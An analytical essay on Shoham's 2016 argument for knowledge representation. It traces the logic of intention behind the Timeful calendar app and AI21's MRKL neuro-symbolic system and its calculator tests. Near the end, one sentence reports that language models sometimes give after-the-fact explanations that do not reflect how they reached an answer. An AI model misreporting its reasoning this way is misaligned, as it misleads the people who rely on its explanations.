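# Yoav Shoham's essay "Why Knowledge Representation Matters" and symbolic AI

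## What the 2016 essay argues

*Why Knowledge Representation Matters* is a three-page essay by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, published in the January 2016 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Shoham was then an emeritus professor at Stanford University and a principal scientist at Google. He argued that artificial intelligence research had moved too far from logic towards machine learning and had lost something valuable in the process. He made the case mostly through the story of Timeful, a calendar app made by a company he had co-founded, which Google bought in 2015.

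### Symbolic AI and machine learning

Symbolic AI works by applying explicit rules or procedures to symbols with a fixed meaning, such as logical formulas. Knowledge representation (KR) is the part of AI that writes down facts, concepts and rules in an explicit form that a program can store and reason with. A very small knowledge base might hold one fact and one rule:

- Fact: Tweety is a bird. *Bird(Tweety)*
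- Rule: every bird flies. *∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x))*
- Conclusion: Tweety flies. *Flies(Tweety)*

The program reaches this conclusion without any data about flying birds. It substitutes Tweety for *x*, checks that the rule's condition holds, and stores the conclusion. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Baral and De Giacomo, 2015) traces the idea to John McCarthy, who proposed in 1959 that the builders of an intelligent system should concentrate on the knowledge it needs. If the system could represent that knowledge and draw conclusions from it automatically, it could deduce how to act.

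If someone then adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, the program contains a contradiction, because in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. People actually believe something closer to "typically, birds fly". Logics that can handle such defaults are called "nonmonotonic", and they were the most visible topic at KR conferences when Brachman surveyed the field in 1990 in *The Future of Knowledge Representation*. He added that researchers had mostly not yet tried them on problems of realistic size.

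A machine learning program learns its rules from examples. It describes each case by a set of measured properties, called its feature space. A program that learns to estimate house prices might describe each house by floor area, age and number of rooms. Every house is then a point in a three-dimensional space, and the program looks for a function from points to prices that fits past sales. If nobody recorded traffic noise, two houses that differ only in noise are the same point, and the program will give them the same price however much sales data it has.

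Shoham writes that AI research shifted its focus from logic in the mid-1990s to learning by 2016. He attributes the shift to machine learning and statistics having provided effective algorithms for problems such as image recognition, which knowledge representation never did. Spell-checking is a smaller example of the appeal of learning. In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defends the use of symbols in AI, describes how programmers used to write rules for likely slips such as doubled or swapped letters. With logs the size of Google's, a program can instead look at what people typed after "teh book".

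Logical reasoning could also require too much computation. *Research Challenges and Opportunities in Knowledge Representation*, a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation edited by Noy and McGuinness (2013), calls the worst-case complexity of complete reasoning "dismal" even for moderately expressive languages. For richer languages, no algorithm can settle every question. Neural networks, meanwhile, could avoid relying on hand-picked features. Hinton, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, credits the back-propagation procedure of the 1980s with letting networks "design their own features". The magazine Noema dates the breakthrough to 2012, when graphics cards were powerful enough for training on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and deep learning (neural networks with many layers) beat all its competitors.

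### The argument

Shoham tells a story and does not number his steps. As an argument it runs roughly like this:

1. Over twenty years attention in AI moved from KR to machine learning and statistics, with real gains on certain kinds of problem.
2. KR includes a kind of "applied philosophy": the logical representation of commonsense notions, with clear semantics.
3. This applied philosophy has practical value, because Timeful owed much of its success to it.
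4. Machine learning requires a feature space and statistics an event space, and these will not always arise without human insight.
5. Therefore the pendulum has swung too far, and researchers should bring machine learning and KR together in a broader approach to AI.

"Clear semantics" means a definite account of what each formula represents in the world. Brachman explained that KR researchers care about this because, without an underlying logic, a representation language means only whatever the program happens to do with it. In Timeful's case, the commonsense notion was intention, which a person takes on when she plans to do something.

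An event space is the collection of outcomes to which a statistician assigns probabilities. Before a company can estimate how likely a user is to finish a task, somebody has to decide what counts as a task and whether doing it a day late counts as finishing it. More data cannot settle those questions, because the data do not exist in usable form until someone has answered them. Timeful illustrates the related claim about feature spaces. The app's basic record, the "intention object", was a feature vector (a list of properties such as duration, timing and place), and the scheduling algorithms ran on it. Shoham argues that a philosophical analysis of intention helped his team choose those properties.

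Shoham wrote that even the keenest enthusiast for deep learning will not argue that feature spaces always appear unaided, "unless you work for Google, and are only interested in cats". In a footnote he said he was counting on his Google colleagues' sense of humour.

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The network learned, without labels, to encode each image and rebuild it from the code. The researchers then searched for single units that responded to one kind of object. The best unit for human faces distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. The network had also become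 sensitive to cat faces, a famous result that Markoff (2012) reported in the *New York Times* article *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*.

Shoham concedes more with this joke than he seems to. When Le and colleagues removed the pictures containing faces from the training set, accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned the feature from the data. Starting from the learned features, the team reached 15.8% accuracy in sorting ImageNet pictures into 22,000 categories, a relative improvement of 70% on the previous best. The design still relied on human insight, since removing one hand-chosen component, which evens out local contrast, lowered the best face unit's accuracy to 78.5%. But that insight was about how to build a learner. Nobody on the team had to analyse what a face is, which is the kind of conceptual analysis Shoham was defending. His claim looks better for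 calendars than for cats, since a person's commitments are not visible in pictures.

### What Shoham did not claim

Shoham's claim was more modest than the one commonly attributed to him, that explicit knowledge representation (KR) remains essential to AI. He thought one could make a case for KR as a whole, but he set it aside. He called the achievements of machine learning "fantastic" and denied that his argument made them less important. He also denied that every philosophical puzzle has a practical use.

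Shoham wavered on whether KR was essential even to Timeful. He wrote of the app's reception and sale that "None of this would have happened were it not for KR", but on the next page he asked whether someone could have reached the same insights without KR or philosophy, and answered "Possibly". His closing comparison fits the second statement better. A car designer needs wheels and might as well not reinvent them, especially if the new ones would come out "not quite round". This implies that the KR literature saves a designer time and mistakes, but that a gifted designer could manage without it.

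The essay does not discuss AI safety or language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Anyone who cites it in debates about those topics is extending its argument beyond what it covers.

### What one case can establish

Shoham gives two examples of design decisions that his team took from the philosophical literature. If he remembers them correctly, the literature was useful at least once, which is enough to refute the view that the logical analysis of everyday notions has no practical use. Much more evidence would be needed to conclude that a whole field has its priorities wrong.

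Shoham is the only source for the essay's account of Timeful. He wrote the 2009 paper, helped start the company, and later worked for its buyer, so he would naturally see the sale as a result of the paper. As evidence of success he cites favourable press, some 2,000 emails from users in the first month, and the acquisition. None of this shows how much KR contributed compared with the rest of the product. By his own description, Timeful also relied on scheduling algorithms, some of them machine learning, and on behavioural science, with the behavioural economist Dan Ariely on the team. Shoham calls the representation of intentions the most fundamental part, but users who wrote emotional emails may have been grateful for any of these parts.

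Shoham conceded that others might have found the same ideas without KR, but replied that "the fact is no one did" and that he did not think this an accident. He may be right, but it is also possible that few people tried to build something like Timeful, or that others tried and ran out of money. Founders also don't usually write essays about philosophically inspired start-ups that failed. To support the claim that the ideas depended on KR, one would have to look beyond this single case and compare several products, some whose designers drew on KR and some whose designers did not.

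The claim about feature spaces has a different weakness. Shoham's wording makes it almost certainly true, because one exception is enough to justify "not always". But the claim concerns human insight in general. An experienced secretary could also notice that errands and meetings compete for the same hours and belong in the same plan. To conclude that KR matters because people must help, Shoham also has to claim that logic and philosophy supply this sort of insight better than other sources do, and his only evidence for that is again Timeful.

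Shoham could have cited other successes of KR in general. According to Noy and McGuinness's workshop report, KR contributed to Apple's Siri, Google's Knowledge Graph and Watson, the IBM system that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions. The report also describes the Gene Ontology, a formal vocabulary of almost 40,000 classes that biologists use to label what genes do. These are larger successes than a calendar app, but they fit his narrower thesis badly. The workshop participants classified Siri and Watson as "KR-Lite" and acknowledged that Siri "does not appear to depend heavily on detailed knowledge representations". The Gene Ontology does contain substantial knowledge representation, but it covers cell biology rather than common sense.

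### Whether other KR researchers shared the complaint

KR researchers only partly shared the essay's outlook. In their surveys of the field, they did not sound as if AI had left them behind. Baral and De Giacomo called KR a well-established field whose methods were being taken up by other disciplines, including video understanding and natural language. Noy and McGuinness open their report by stating that intelligent systems "in every area of science" rely critically on KR. Researchers reporting to a funding agency have reasons to sound confident, so this is weak evidence about the field's actual standing, but it does suggest that regret was not their usual tone.

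There was much more agreement about joining KR with machine learning. In the same report, Pascal Hitzler and Lise Getoor described a growing need for research that connects the two. They argued that learning programs needed representations rich enough to capture different kinds of objects, the relations between them and how these change over time. KR could in turn incorporate structures that learning programs discover in data. Shoham had reached a similar conclusion more than two years earlier, though he did not mention a pendulum.

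Brachman had used the same pendulum image in 1990 to criticise a trend within KR. A formal semantics had become obligatory for every new system, experiments had become less common, and he worried that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards theory, opening a rift between the formalists and the people who built applications. So one of its own practitioners had already thought the logic-centred AI that Shoham missed in 2016 was lopsided. The Timeful story partly answers Brachman's worry, because it shows a formalist's paper ending up in an application.

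Shoham saw a hopeful sign in a symposium at Stanford in March 2015. AAAI, the association that ran it, called for papers on methods combining the strengths of symbolic approaches and deep learning, and three of the four organisers worked at Google. Garcez, Besold and colleagues (2015) contributed a paper on such combinations, *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. One of them, Thomas Icard, had worked with Shoham on the logic of intention. Doug Lenat and Michael Witbrock came from Cyc, a project that has been writing down common sense in logical form since 1984. According to Cyc's *Doug Lenat and Michael Whitbrock Speak at Stanford AI Symposium*, they urged researchers to scale up symbolic reasoning as others had scaled up neural networks, and expected a hybrid to be the most fruitful approach.

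Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, spoke at the same symposium and compared symbols to the aether, the medium physicists once thought light needed in order to travel. This account comes from Marcus, who also spoke there and is not neutral, but the title of Hinton's talk, "Aetherial Symbols", supports it. Marcus adds that Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio ended their 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature* by calling for symbol manipulation to be replaced, and did not mention reconciling the two approaches.

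## From a logic of intention to a calendar app, 1987 to 2015

In his essay, Shoham traces the software that Google bought in 2015 back to a 1987 philosophy book. The intermediate step is his own paper, *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), whose title he slightly misquotes.

### Intention in philosophy and in logic

Before the 1980s most philosophers thought that intentions reduce to beliefs and desires. As van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) recount in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, Michael Bratman argued against this in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which became influential in both philosophy and AI. Bratman pointed out that intentions have norms of their own. Someone can rationally want to spend Saturday in Paris and also want to spend it in London, but she can't rationally intend both once she knows that one rules out the other.

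Intentions also save thought. A person who has decided on Paris can stop comparing cities and start looking at trains. People normally resist reconsidering their plans, partly because undoing one can undo others. Pacuit (2011), in the lecture *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Bratman's example of a man who believes he will be at Tanner Library this afternoon because he intends to go there. If he reconsiders going, he has to stop relying on that belief and on others that depend on the same intention. Bratman thought keeping track of these changes could become complicated and demanding.

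Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned these ideas into a formal logic. Its central notion is the persistent goal, which an agent has if it wants something to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and will not give up the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. To intend an action is, roughly, to have the persistent goal of doing it knowingly. A 1994 survey page titled *Cohen and Levesque* lists seven properties the two wanted a theory of intention to capture. Two of these later mattered for Timeful. An agent's intentions keep it from adopting conflicting ones, and the agent tracks whether its attempts succeed and tends to try again if they fail.

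The logic was often cited but complicated. According to van Zee and colleagues, nobody investigated its basic mathematical properties, such as whether it could have a complete set of axioms. A 2008 textbook that Shoham co-wrote calls the approach "the road to hell".

In the essay, Shoham objects that the basic statements in Cohen and Levesque's formalism, such as "I intend to read this book", have no time attached. He thought this left it unclear what the person is committed to, or how the commitment would lead her to act, and he suggested that readers with a teenager at home would recognize the problem. He preferred to start from intentions with exact hours, such as reading the book on Saturday between two and four in the afternoon. Vaguer intentions, such as reading for a few hours sometime this weekend, can then be defined from exact ones.

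### The database perspective

Shoham's 2009 paper treats intention as a problem of data management. A planner works out what to do, by methods that the theory ignores, and stores the results in two databases. The belief database holds facts with times attached. The intention database holds pairs (*a*, *t*), each meaning that the agent will take action *a* at time *t*. Every action has preconditions, which make it possible, and postconditions, which are true once the agent has done it. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*, summarise Shoham's requirements in four conditions:

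1. The agent's beliefs are consistent with each other.
2. The agent intends at most one action for any given moment.
3. If the agent intends an action, it believes that the postconditions will hold.
4. If the agent intends an action, it does not believe that the preconditions fail.

The last two conditions treat an action's preconditions and its effects differently. Someone who intends to take tomorrow's train to Paris should plan on being in Paris, so that she can arrange to have dinner there. She doesn't have to believe that there are still tickets, as long as she doesn't believe the train is sold out. Shoham chose this optimistic rule because planners often commit to an action first and work out how to make it possible later. Bratman was stricter. He thought it irrational to intend an end and believe that it requires intending some means, but not intend those means.

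For beliefs alone, a theory of this kind already existed. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and their initials give it the name AGM. It sets out rules for how a consistent set of beliefs should change when new information arrives. Three of them are:

- After the change, the agent believes the new information.
- If the new information is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives up nothing.
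- If the new information is consistent in itself, the resulting beliefs are consistent too.

These rules usually leave a choice about which beliefs to give up. Someone who believes that Tweety is a bird and that all birds fly, then learns that Tweety doesn't fly, can give up either belief. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved in 1991 that following the full set of AGM rules amounts to ranking possible situations by plausibility and moving to the most plausible ones in which the new information is true. Shoham wanted to extend this kind of theory to two databases, where a change in one can force changes in the other.

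Suppose Maya's car is at the garage for repairs. At 8 a.m. she has three intentions: (*collect the car*, 9), (*drive to her aunt's*, 11) and (*phone the bank*, 14). She believes that the car will stay at the garage unless she collects it, and that if she collects it, she will still have it at 11. Then she learns that the garage is closed all day.

1. Collecting the car requires an open garage. Maya now believes that this precondition fails, so condition 4 forces out (*collect the car*, 9).
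2. She believed that she would have the car at 10 only because she intended to collect it. That belief goes too, and since the car stays where it is unless she collects it, she now believes that she will not have it at 11.
3. Driving requires the car, so condition 4 also forces out (*drive to her aunt's*, 11), along with the belief that she will be at her aunt's by noon.
4. Phoning the bank requires no car, so (*phone the bank*, 14) stays.

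Maya has to give up her intention to drive only because she comes to believe that she won't have the car. If she thought a mechanic might drop it off, she would be unsure, and she could keep the intention under condition 4. Van Zee and Doder's *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions* (2016) describes a similar cascade, in which a cancelled flight to New York removes the intention to attend a conference there and then the intention to visit a colleague afterwards.

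To carry out the second step, a program has to know which beliefs depend on which intentions. Drew McDermott illustrated the problem in 1982 with a hero called Dudley, who finds Nell tied to the railway tracks and plans to rescue her. His database now implies that Nell will be safe, so it deletes the rescue plan as unnecessary, which puts Nell back in danger, and the cycle repeats endlessly. Shoham proposed to mark beliefs that rest on intentions. Later papers call these beliefs "weak" and use "strong" for beliefs about what is possible or inevitable whatever the agent intends. If Dudley plans from his strong beliefs alone, he keeps the plan, because his belief that Nell will be safe rests on his intention to rescue her and is therefore weak.

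### The 2010 logic and its correction

The 2009 paper was largely informal, and Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham supplied a formal logic in 2010. In this logic, a path is a complete history, past and future, of which facts hold at each moment and which action the agent takes next. A statement is possible now (written with the symbol ◇) if it is true on some path that matches the current one up to now. Beliefs and intentions cohere if there is a possible path on which the preconditions of every intended action hold. They also stated a theorem like Katsuno and Mendelzon's for revising beliefs and intentions together, but left out the proofs.

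In 2015 van Zee and colleagues showed that the logic was faulty. One of its axioms was

*pre(a)ₜ → ◇do(a)ₜ*

or in words: if the preconditions of an action hold at time *t*, it is possible that the agent does it at *t*. This looks harmless, but *t* may already lie in the past. Suppose a cook had everything she needed for pancakes at 8 and made porridge instead. At 9 it is still true that the preconditions for pancakes held at 8, but it is no longer possible that she made pancakes at 8. So the axiom is unsound, meaning that it can be false in situations the logic allows.

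Replacing the axiom would not have been enough. An infinite list of statements could contain, for each time, the statement that *p* is true then and the statement that *p* is possibly false then. Any finite part of the list can be true, because one can judge it from a moment before all the times it mentions, when the future is still open. The whole list can't be true, because *p* is already true at whatever moment one judges it from, and so can't possibly be false then. A finite proof uses only finitely many premises, so no sound proof can derive the contradiction. No system of finite proofs for this logic is therefore both sound and complete.

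The 2010 coherence test was also too weak. In the paper's example, a household robot intends to fetch the newspaper at time 0, bring it to its owner at time 1 and make ham and eggs for breakfast at time 2. Its beliefs include a path on which the preconditions of all three actions hold but the robot does none of them. That path is enough for the robot to pass the test, even though the precondition for bringing the newspaper does not hold on the path the robot is actually following.

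The 2015 paper attached a time to the "possibly" operator itself, so that a formula could express what was possible as of a given moment, and gave sound and complete axioms for the resulting logic. It also proposed a stricter coherence test, which requires the agent's beliefs, combined with the preconditions and postconditions of everything it intends, to be consistent.

This test was also too weak, because it still checked each action's preconditions separately. In van Zee and Doder's running example, a researcher has enough money for a conference in July or one in August, but not both. If she stays at home in July, she could have afforded the July conference and can still afford the August one. The precondition for each trip therefore holds at its own time, even though she can't take both trips.

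The 2020 paper, which Icard and Pacuit co-wrote, solves this by giving preconditions to whole sequences of actions. The formula *pre(a, b)ₜ* says that the agent can do *a* at time *t* and then *b*. A set of intentions is coherent with the agent's beliefs if the agent can consider possible some sequence that contains every intended action at its intended time, with any actions at all in the gaps. If *a* and *b* are the only actions, and the agent intends *a* at time 1 and *b* at time 3, the condition is

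*◇₀(pre(a, a, b)₁ ∨ pre(a, b, b)₁)*

The paper proves that the new logic is sound and complete, and it proves a theorem about revision of the kind that the 2010 paper had stated without proof. An agent revises its strong beliefs first, without considering its intentions, which prevents wishful thinking. It then adopts a new intention if that intention is achievable by itself, even if this means dropping every older one, but it drops no more intentions than it must.

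An agent's plans can depend on whether it considers a new belief and a new intention together or one at a time. Suppose someone intends to see the dentist and then eat out. She learns that she can't eat after the dentist, and she also decides to go to the cinema at the time she had set aside for eating. If she considers both changes together, she keeps the dentist and replaces the meal with the cinema. If she deals with the new belief first, she might cancel the dentist to save the meal, then cancel the meal for the cinema, and end up with only the cinema when she could have kept the dentist too.

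Van Zee and colleagues discuss an odd consequence of allowing any action in the gaps. Their robot, Bobby, can't afford both food and cleaning equipment. If it could rob a bank between the two purchases, intending both would be coherent, and Bobby would come to believe that it will rob a bank. Whoever builds Bobby has to rule this out explicitly, either by giving it the strong belief that it will never rob a bank or by leaving robbery out of its list of actions.

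### What reached the product

Shoham's path to Timeful began with a grant application, when a potential funder asked him to suggest uses for his work. He realised that he dealt with intentions every day in his calendar, that they were all rigid meetings and events, and that the calendar was not very different from his late grandfather's. Jacob Bank, a new doctoral student, soon led the resulting project at Stanford. Dan Ariely joined, and by early 2013 they had decided to start a company.

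Timeful's data model was a much richer version of the pair (*a*, *t*). An intention object had a description in words and conditions such as a place or the tools the user needed. It also had fields for when she could do the activity, when she should do it and how long it would take. She could fill in the times as precisely or vaguely as she liked. The conditions look like the preconditions of the logic, though Shoham doesn't make the comparison. Users never saw this structure. As of April 2015, they chose between events (such as meetings), tasks (a phone call), habits (jogging three times a week) and projects (a long report).

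Since all four were intention objects, the team wondered why to-do lists have checkmarks and calendar events do not. They went back to the idea that intending something means being committed to tracking it and making it happen. They decided that a meeting is accomplished by being scheduled, so events got no checkmark and everything else did. Users could add a separate task for a meeting's goal if it might not be achieved.

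This answer does not quite follow from the philosophy. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent that intends to attend a meeting keeps this as a goal until it believes that it has attended or never will. Putting the meeting in a calendar produces neither belief, so the agent keeps the goal. The team found the right question in the literature, but they answered it with their own judgement about how people use calendars.

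The rule about dates follows the 2009 paper more closely. Shoham calls most to-do systems "lists of shame", full of tasks people write down and never do. Timeful therefore required every task to have a "do on" or "do by" date. With a "do by" date, the app chose a time before the deadline and put the task on the calendar alongside events. The user could change the time, and if an event later took the slot, the app moved the task.

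In the theory, the databases do not move tasks. When a new intention conflicts with (*a*, *t*), the revision rules can drop the old pair, but the planner must propose a new time. The 2020 paper still leaves goals to future work, though they would help an agent replace an intention instead of just discarding it. Timeful had to handle rescheduling from the start, since a calendar that only deleted tasks would be of little use.

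### Launch and sale

Timeful came out for the iPhone on July 31, 2014. That day, Fortune's *This app can help you read this article without getting distracted* (2014) said it looked at first glance like "a slightly souped-up calendar tool". VentureBeat's *Hey procrastinators, Timeful's new iOS app will help you manage your time* reported that the company had raised $6.8 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, and that tests with a small group of users had not yet produced significant trends to share. The flood of user emails that Shoham cites arrived the following month.

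Google announced the purchase in May 2015. It wrote in a blog post that Timeful would "help make getting things done in your life even easier" (quoted in Fortune, 2015). Van Zee and Doder wrote in 2016 that Google aimed to integrate the app into its calendar software.

### How direct the link was

Shoham claims "a direct link" between the 2009 paper and the company's success. His account supports some historical link, because the paper led to the grant application, and the application led to the project from which the company grew. But he also says the founders were driven less by the specifics of their research than by seeing how acute the problem of time management was and how badly existing tools dealt with it. They might therefore have started a similar company after a different research project.

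The paper's influence on the design is easier to see, since it suggested a single store for all intentions and argued for attaching times to them. It had less influence on the checkmark, because the idea that intention involves commitment was already in Bratman and in Cohen and Levesque. The company itself credited "Behavioral Science and Sophisticated Algorithms" in the headline of its press release, which BGR (2014) reprinted. That is only weak evidence against Shoham, because a company would be unlikely to advertise the philosophy of intention behind a consumer app.

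Shoham describes the app's data model, scheduling algorithms and behavioural nudges, but mentions no logical inference, such as a component that checked the four conditions or revised intentions by AGM-style rules. When Timeful moved a task to make room for a meeting, it may have just searched for the next suitable gap.

The team also built and launched the app years before anyone had a correct version of the logic. Some of the errors could hardly have affected a calendar, which never has to reason from infinitely many premises. The weak coherence test could have caused trouble in software that relied on it, for example by accepting two trips when the user could afford either one but not both. Shoham mentions no such trouble, and he writes that many of the technical details "are not relevant here". The timing and what he leaves out suggest, though they don't prove, that the analysis of intention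 mattered more to Timeful than the formalism did.

A defender of the formalism could reply that the analysis came from it. Shoham came to dated intentions by disagreeing with Cohen and Levesque about what the basic statement of a logic should be, and someone who wrote about commitment only in prose might never have had to decide that question. This seems somewhat plausible. It would make formalizing useful to a designer even when the resulting logic is wrong, though this is a smaller benefit than having a correct logic to build on.

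## Shoham's position at AI21 Labs, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Shoham founded AI21 Labs in Tel Aviv with the entrepreneur Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua, founder of the driving-technology company Mobileye. AI21 built language models, and Shoham soon argued in public that such models needed symbols. At first he made a much stronger claim than he had in 2016.

### A forecast for 2022

In *Language models that reason*, a forecast for 2022 in the AI newsletter The Batch, Shoham predicted that work on language would "re-embrace symbolic reasoning". His main example was arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21's own Jurassic-1 could add numbers of one or two digits but produced nonsense when asked for 1,123 + 5,813. Shoham found this unsurprising, because people don't learn addition merely by observing examples either; someone teaches them the principles.

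He extended the point to reasoning about time, space, causality, knowledge and belief, the sort of everyday notions KR researchers analyse. He wrote that the symbols and reasoning involved "don't emerge from the statistics encoded in the weights" of a trained network. In 2016 he had claimed only that feature spaces won't always arise without human insight. In The Batch he allowed no exceptions, so a single network that learned to reason reliably from examples would disprove his claim.

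The comparison with schoolchildren gives the claim little support, because a language model's training data may also include many textbooks that explain how to carry a digit. GPT-3's failure showed that one network had not learned long addition, but it did not show that no network could.

Shoham expected models with access to symbolic reasoning to be more reliable and to explain their answers in a way people could follow, which would make them usable in finance, law and medicine. He wrote that he and his co-founders had started AI21 to add such reasoning to neural networks.

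### The MRKL system

AI21 presented its own attempt in May 2022. Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022), in *MRKL Systems*, a paper with Shoham among its 17 authors, described a neuro-symbolic system, meaning one that joins neural networks with symbolic parts such as a calculator or a database. MRKL is pronounced "miracle" and stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. The paper starts from four limits of language models:

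1. They lack current information, such as today's exchange rate.
2. They lack private information, such as a company's list of clients.
3. They reason unreliably, for example when adding four-digit numbers.
4. Further training on one task improves a model at that task but costs it versatility, and running a separate huge model for every task is too expensive.

Only the third limit concerns reasoning. Even a perfect reasoner would have to look up the exchange rate, so part of the case for MRKL does not depend on whether reasoning can emerge in a network.

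A MRKL system consists of a router and a set of modules. Some modules are neural, including a large general-purpose language model and smaller specialised ones. Others are symbolic, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. The router, a trained neural network, sends each request to the module that seems best suited, and the output goes to the user or to another module. If no specialised module fits, the request goes to the general language model. Engineers can add a module without retraining the others, but they must retrain the router. The choice of module also provides a simple explanation of the answer, such as that it came from the calculator.

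AI21 called its version Jurassic-X. According to *Neural Nets + Rules = Truer Text*, also from The Batch, Jurassic-X handled factual questions by finding relevant Wikipedia articles, picking out useful passages and giving them to Jurassic-1 with the question.

Passing a request to a neural module is easy because both sides are neural networks. A calculator, however, needs exact arguments, and Karpas and colleagues concentrated on extracting these from ordinary language, such as "I had a dozen tennis balls and lost one. How many are left?"

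1. The router recognises an arithmetic problem and selects the calculator.
2. It turns "a dozen" into 12 and "one" into 1.
3. It identifies the operation as subtraction. The text contains no word like "minus", so this step takes some knowledge of what happens when people lose things.
4. It passes 12 − 1 to the calculator.
5. The calculator returns 11, and the system gives this as its answer.

The calculator can't detect a mistake in the earlier steps. If the router wrongly extracted 12 + 1, the system would answer 13, and that answer would still come from the calculator.

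### The calculator experiments

The team tested the extraction step with a version of Jurassic-1 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short artificial input, here ten tokens long, that goes in front of every request. No test problem appeared in the training set.

In the first experiment they trained the system on 40 single-digit sums, in the form "How much is 5 plus 3?", then tested it on numbers of up to nine digits. For comparison they quoted OpenAI's published results for GPT-3, which had no calculator.

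| Digits per number | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-X, addition | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3, addition | 100% | 80.4% | 25.5% | 9.3% | no result given |

Multiplication worked almost as well, with one slip to 98% at six digits.

The two rows measure different abilities. GPT-3 had to work out the sums, whereas Jurassic-X only had to pass the right numbers and operation to a calculator. When a sum is already in digits, this is mostly copying. In an appendix, the researchers report that the same model also scored 100% at every length without tuning, with just ten worked examples in the prompt.

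Tuning mattered more when the wording was harder. On four-digit numbers written as words, the tuned system scored 95% and the untuned one 62%. At nine digits the scores were 98% and 0%.

The tuned system also had weak spots:

- After training on digits, it scored 15.6% on numbers written as words. Training on words and testing on digits gave 98.7%.
- After training on "How much is *x* over *y*?", it averaged 72.7% on "The ratio of *x* and *y* is". The standard deviation between training runs was 46.5 percentage points, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.
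- After training on multiplication alone, it averaged 48.3% on addition.
- After training on single operations, it scored 100% on sums of three numbers but 1% on questions like "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?"

Karpas and colleagues concluded that there is "no free lunch" in connecting networks to symbolic tools, but that the effort is often manageable if engineers train and test the extraction separately for each tool. Their results support this for simple, predictable wordings. All the questions came from fixed templates, five for each single operation and 29 for pairs of operations, and none told a story like the one about the lost ball. The experiments hardly tested the use of world knowledge, which the researchers had identified as the tricky part.

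### How much should be symbolic

The MRKL paper is more cautious than the forecast in The Batch. It takes no "firm position" on how to divide computation between neural networks and symbolic methods, and predicts that the division will keep changing, though it firmly maintains that some tasks should go to symbolic methods. Elsewhere it is less cautious, stating that certain reasoning "is beyond the reach of the neural approach" and that larger models would still not become as robust as a pocket calculator from the 1970s.

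If a network learned to do long addition reliably, that would refute the flat claim that such reasoning doesn't emerge. The cautious claim could still hold, because it might make sense to give the network a calculator anyway, just as accountants who can add use spreadsheets. The calculator uses less computation and makes fewer mistakes. This engineering claim is easier to defend, and it is closer to what Shoham said in later years.

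### A test for understanding

In The Batch, Shoham had written that language models lack true understanding of any kind, without defining understanding. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, supplied a definition based only on how well an agent answers questions. The questions cover some subject, and each has a certain probability of coming up. Every answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and an answer that scores 0 counts as "ridiculous". An agent understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

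- Its average score is at least a passing grade, for example 0.7.
- Its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is below a very low limit, for example 0.0005.

"I don't know" can be an excellent answer to an unsolved problem and a ridiculous one to 1 + 1.

The second condition takes many questions to check. If an agent gives ridiculous answers at a rate *r*, the probability that it gives none in *n* random questions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For *r* = 0.0005, this probability falls to 5% only at about 6,000 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 as a rule of thumb, which would cost $100,000 if people judged the answers at $10 each.

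Explanations can reduce the number of questions examiners need to ask. Suppose half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature. If the agent reveals a correct procedure for multiplying, the examiners can spend all their remaining questions on literature. This assumes that the agent used the procedure and will always apply it, which is a strong assumption for language models. Shoham said in 2026 that they sometimes explain an answer after the fact in a way that doesn't reflect how they reached it.

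The definition doesn't mention symbols. Leyton-Brown and Shoham argue that an agent's inner workings don't matter if its answers are good enough, so a purely neural system could qualify. They write that "the jury is out" on whether larger models or neuro-symbolic methods are more promising. This is a clear retreat from the statement that symbolic reasoning doesn't emerge from statistics. Symbols still serve as evidence, because an explanation counts only if it is an unambiguous procedure, such as a program, an equation or a database lookup.

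The two also concluded that the language models of the time did not understand any nontrivial subject, but they did not run their own test. They gave one example, a ChatGPT session from November 2023, and said that such cases were not rare. ChatGPT had to say whether event B or event C began first, given that B took place during event A, and that C began after A began and ended before B ended. This information doesn't determine the answer, but ChatGPT first chose B and then, when challenged, chose C, with an explanation each time. This is a real failure at reasoning about time, but by the paper's own mathematics, a single session is very little evidence of how often a model fails.

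Shoham told CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, that understanding also involves compactness (*Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, interview published on April 13, 2026). Memorising products is not enough to understand multiplication, which requires a short procedure that works for every case. A table of all products of two numbers below a billion would need 10¹⁸ entries, whereas the instructions for long multiplication fit on a page.

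This doesn't fit perfectly with the 2024 definition, because a complete table of products would pass that definition's test. Shoham could reply that nobody can build such a table for a large enough subject, so in practice any agent that passes must have found something compact.

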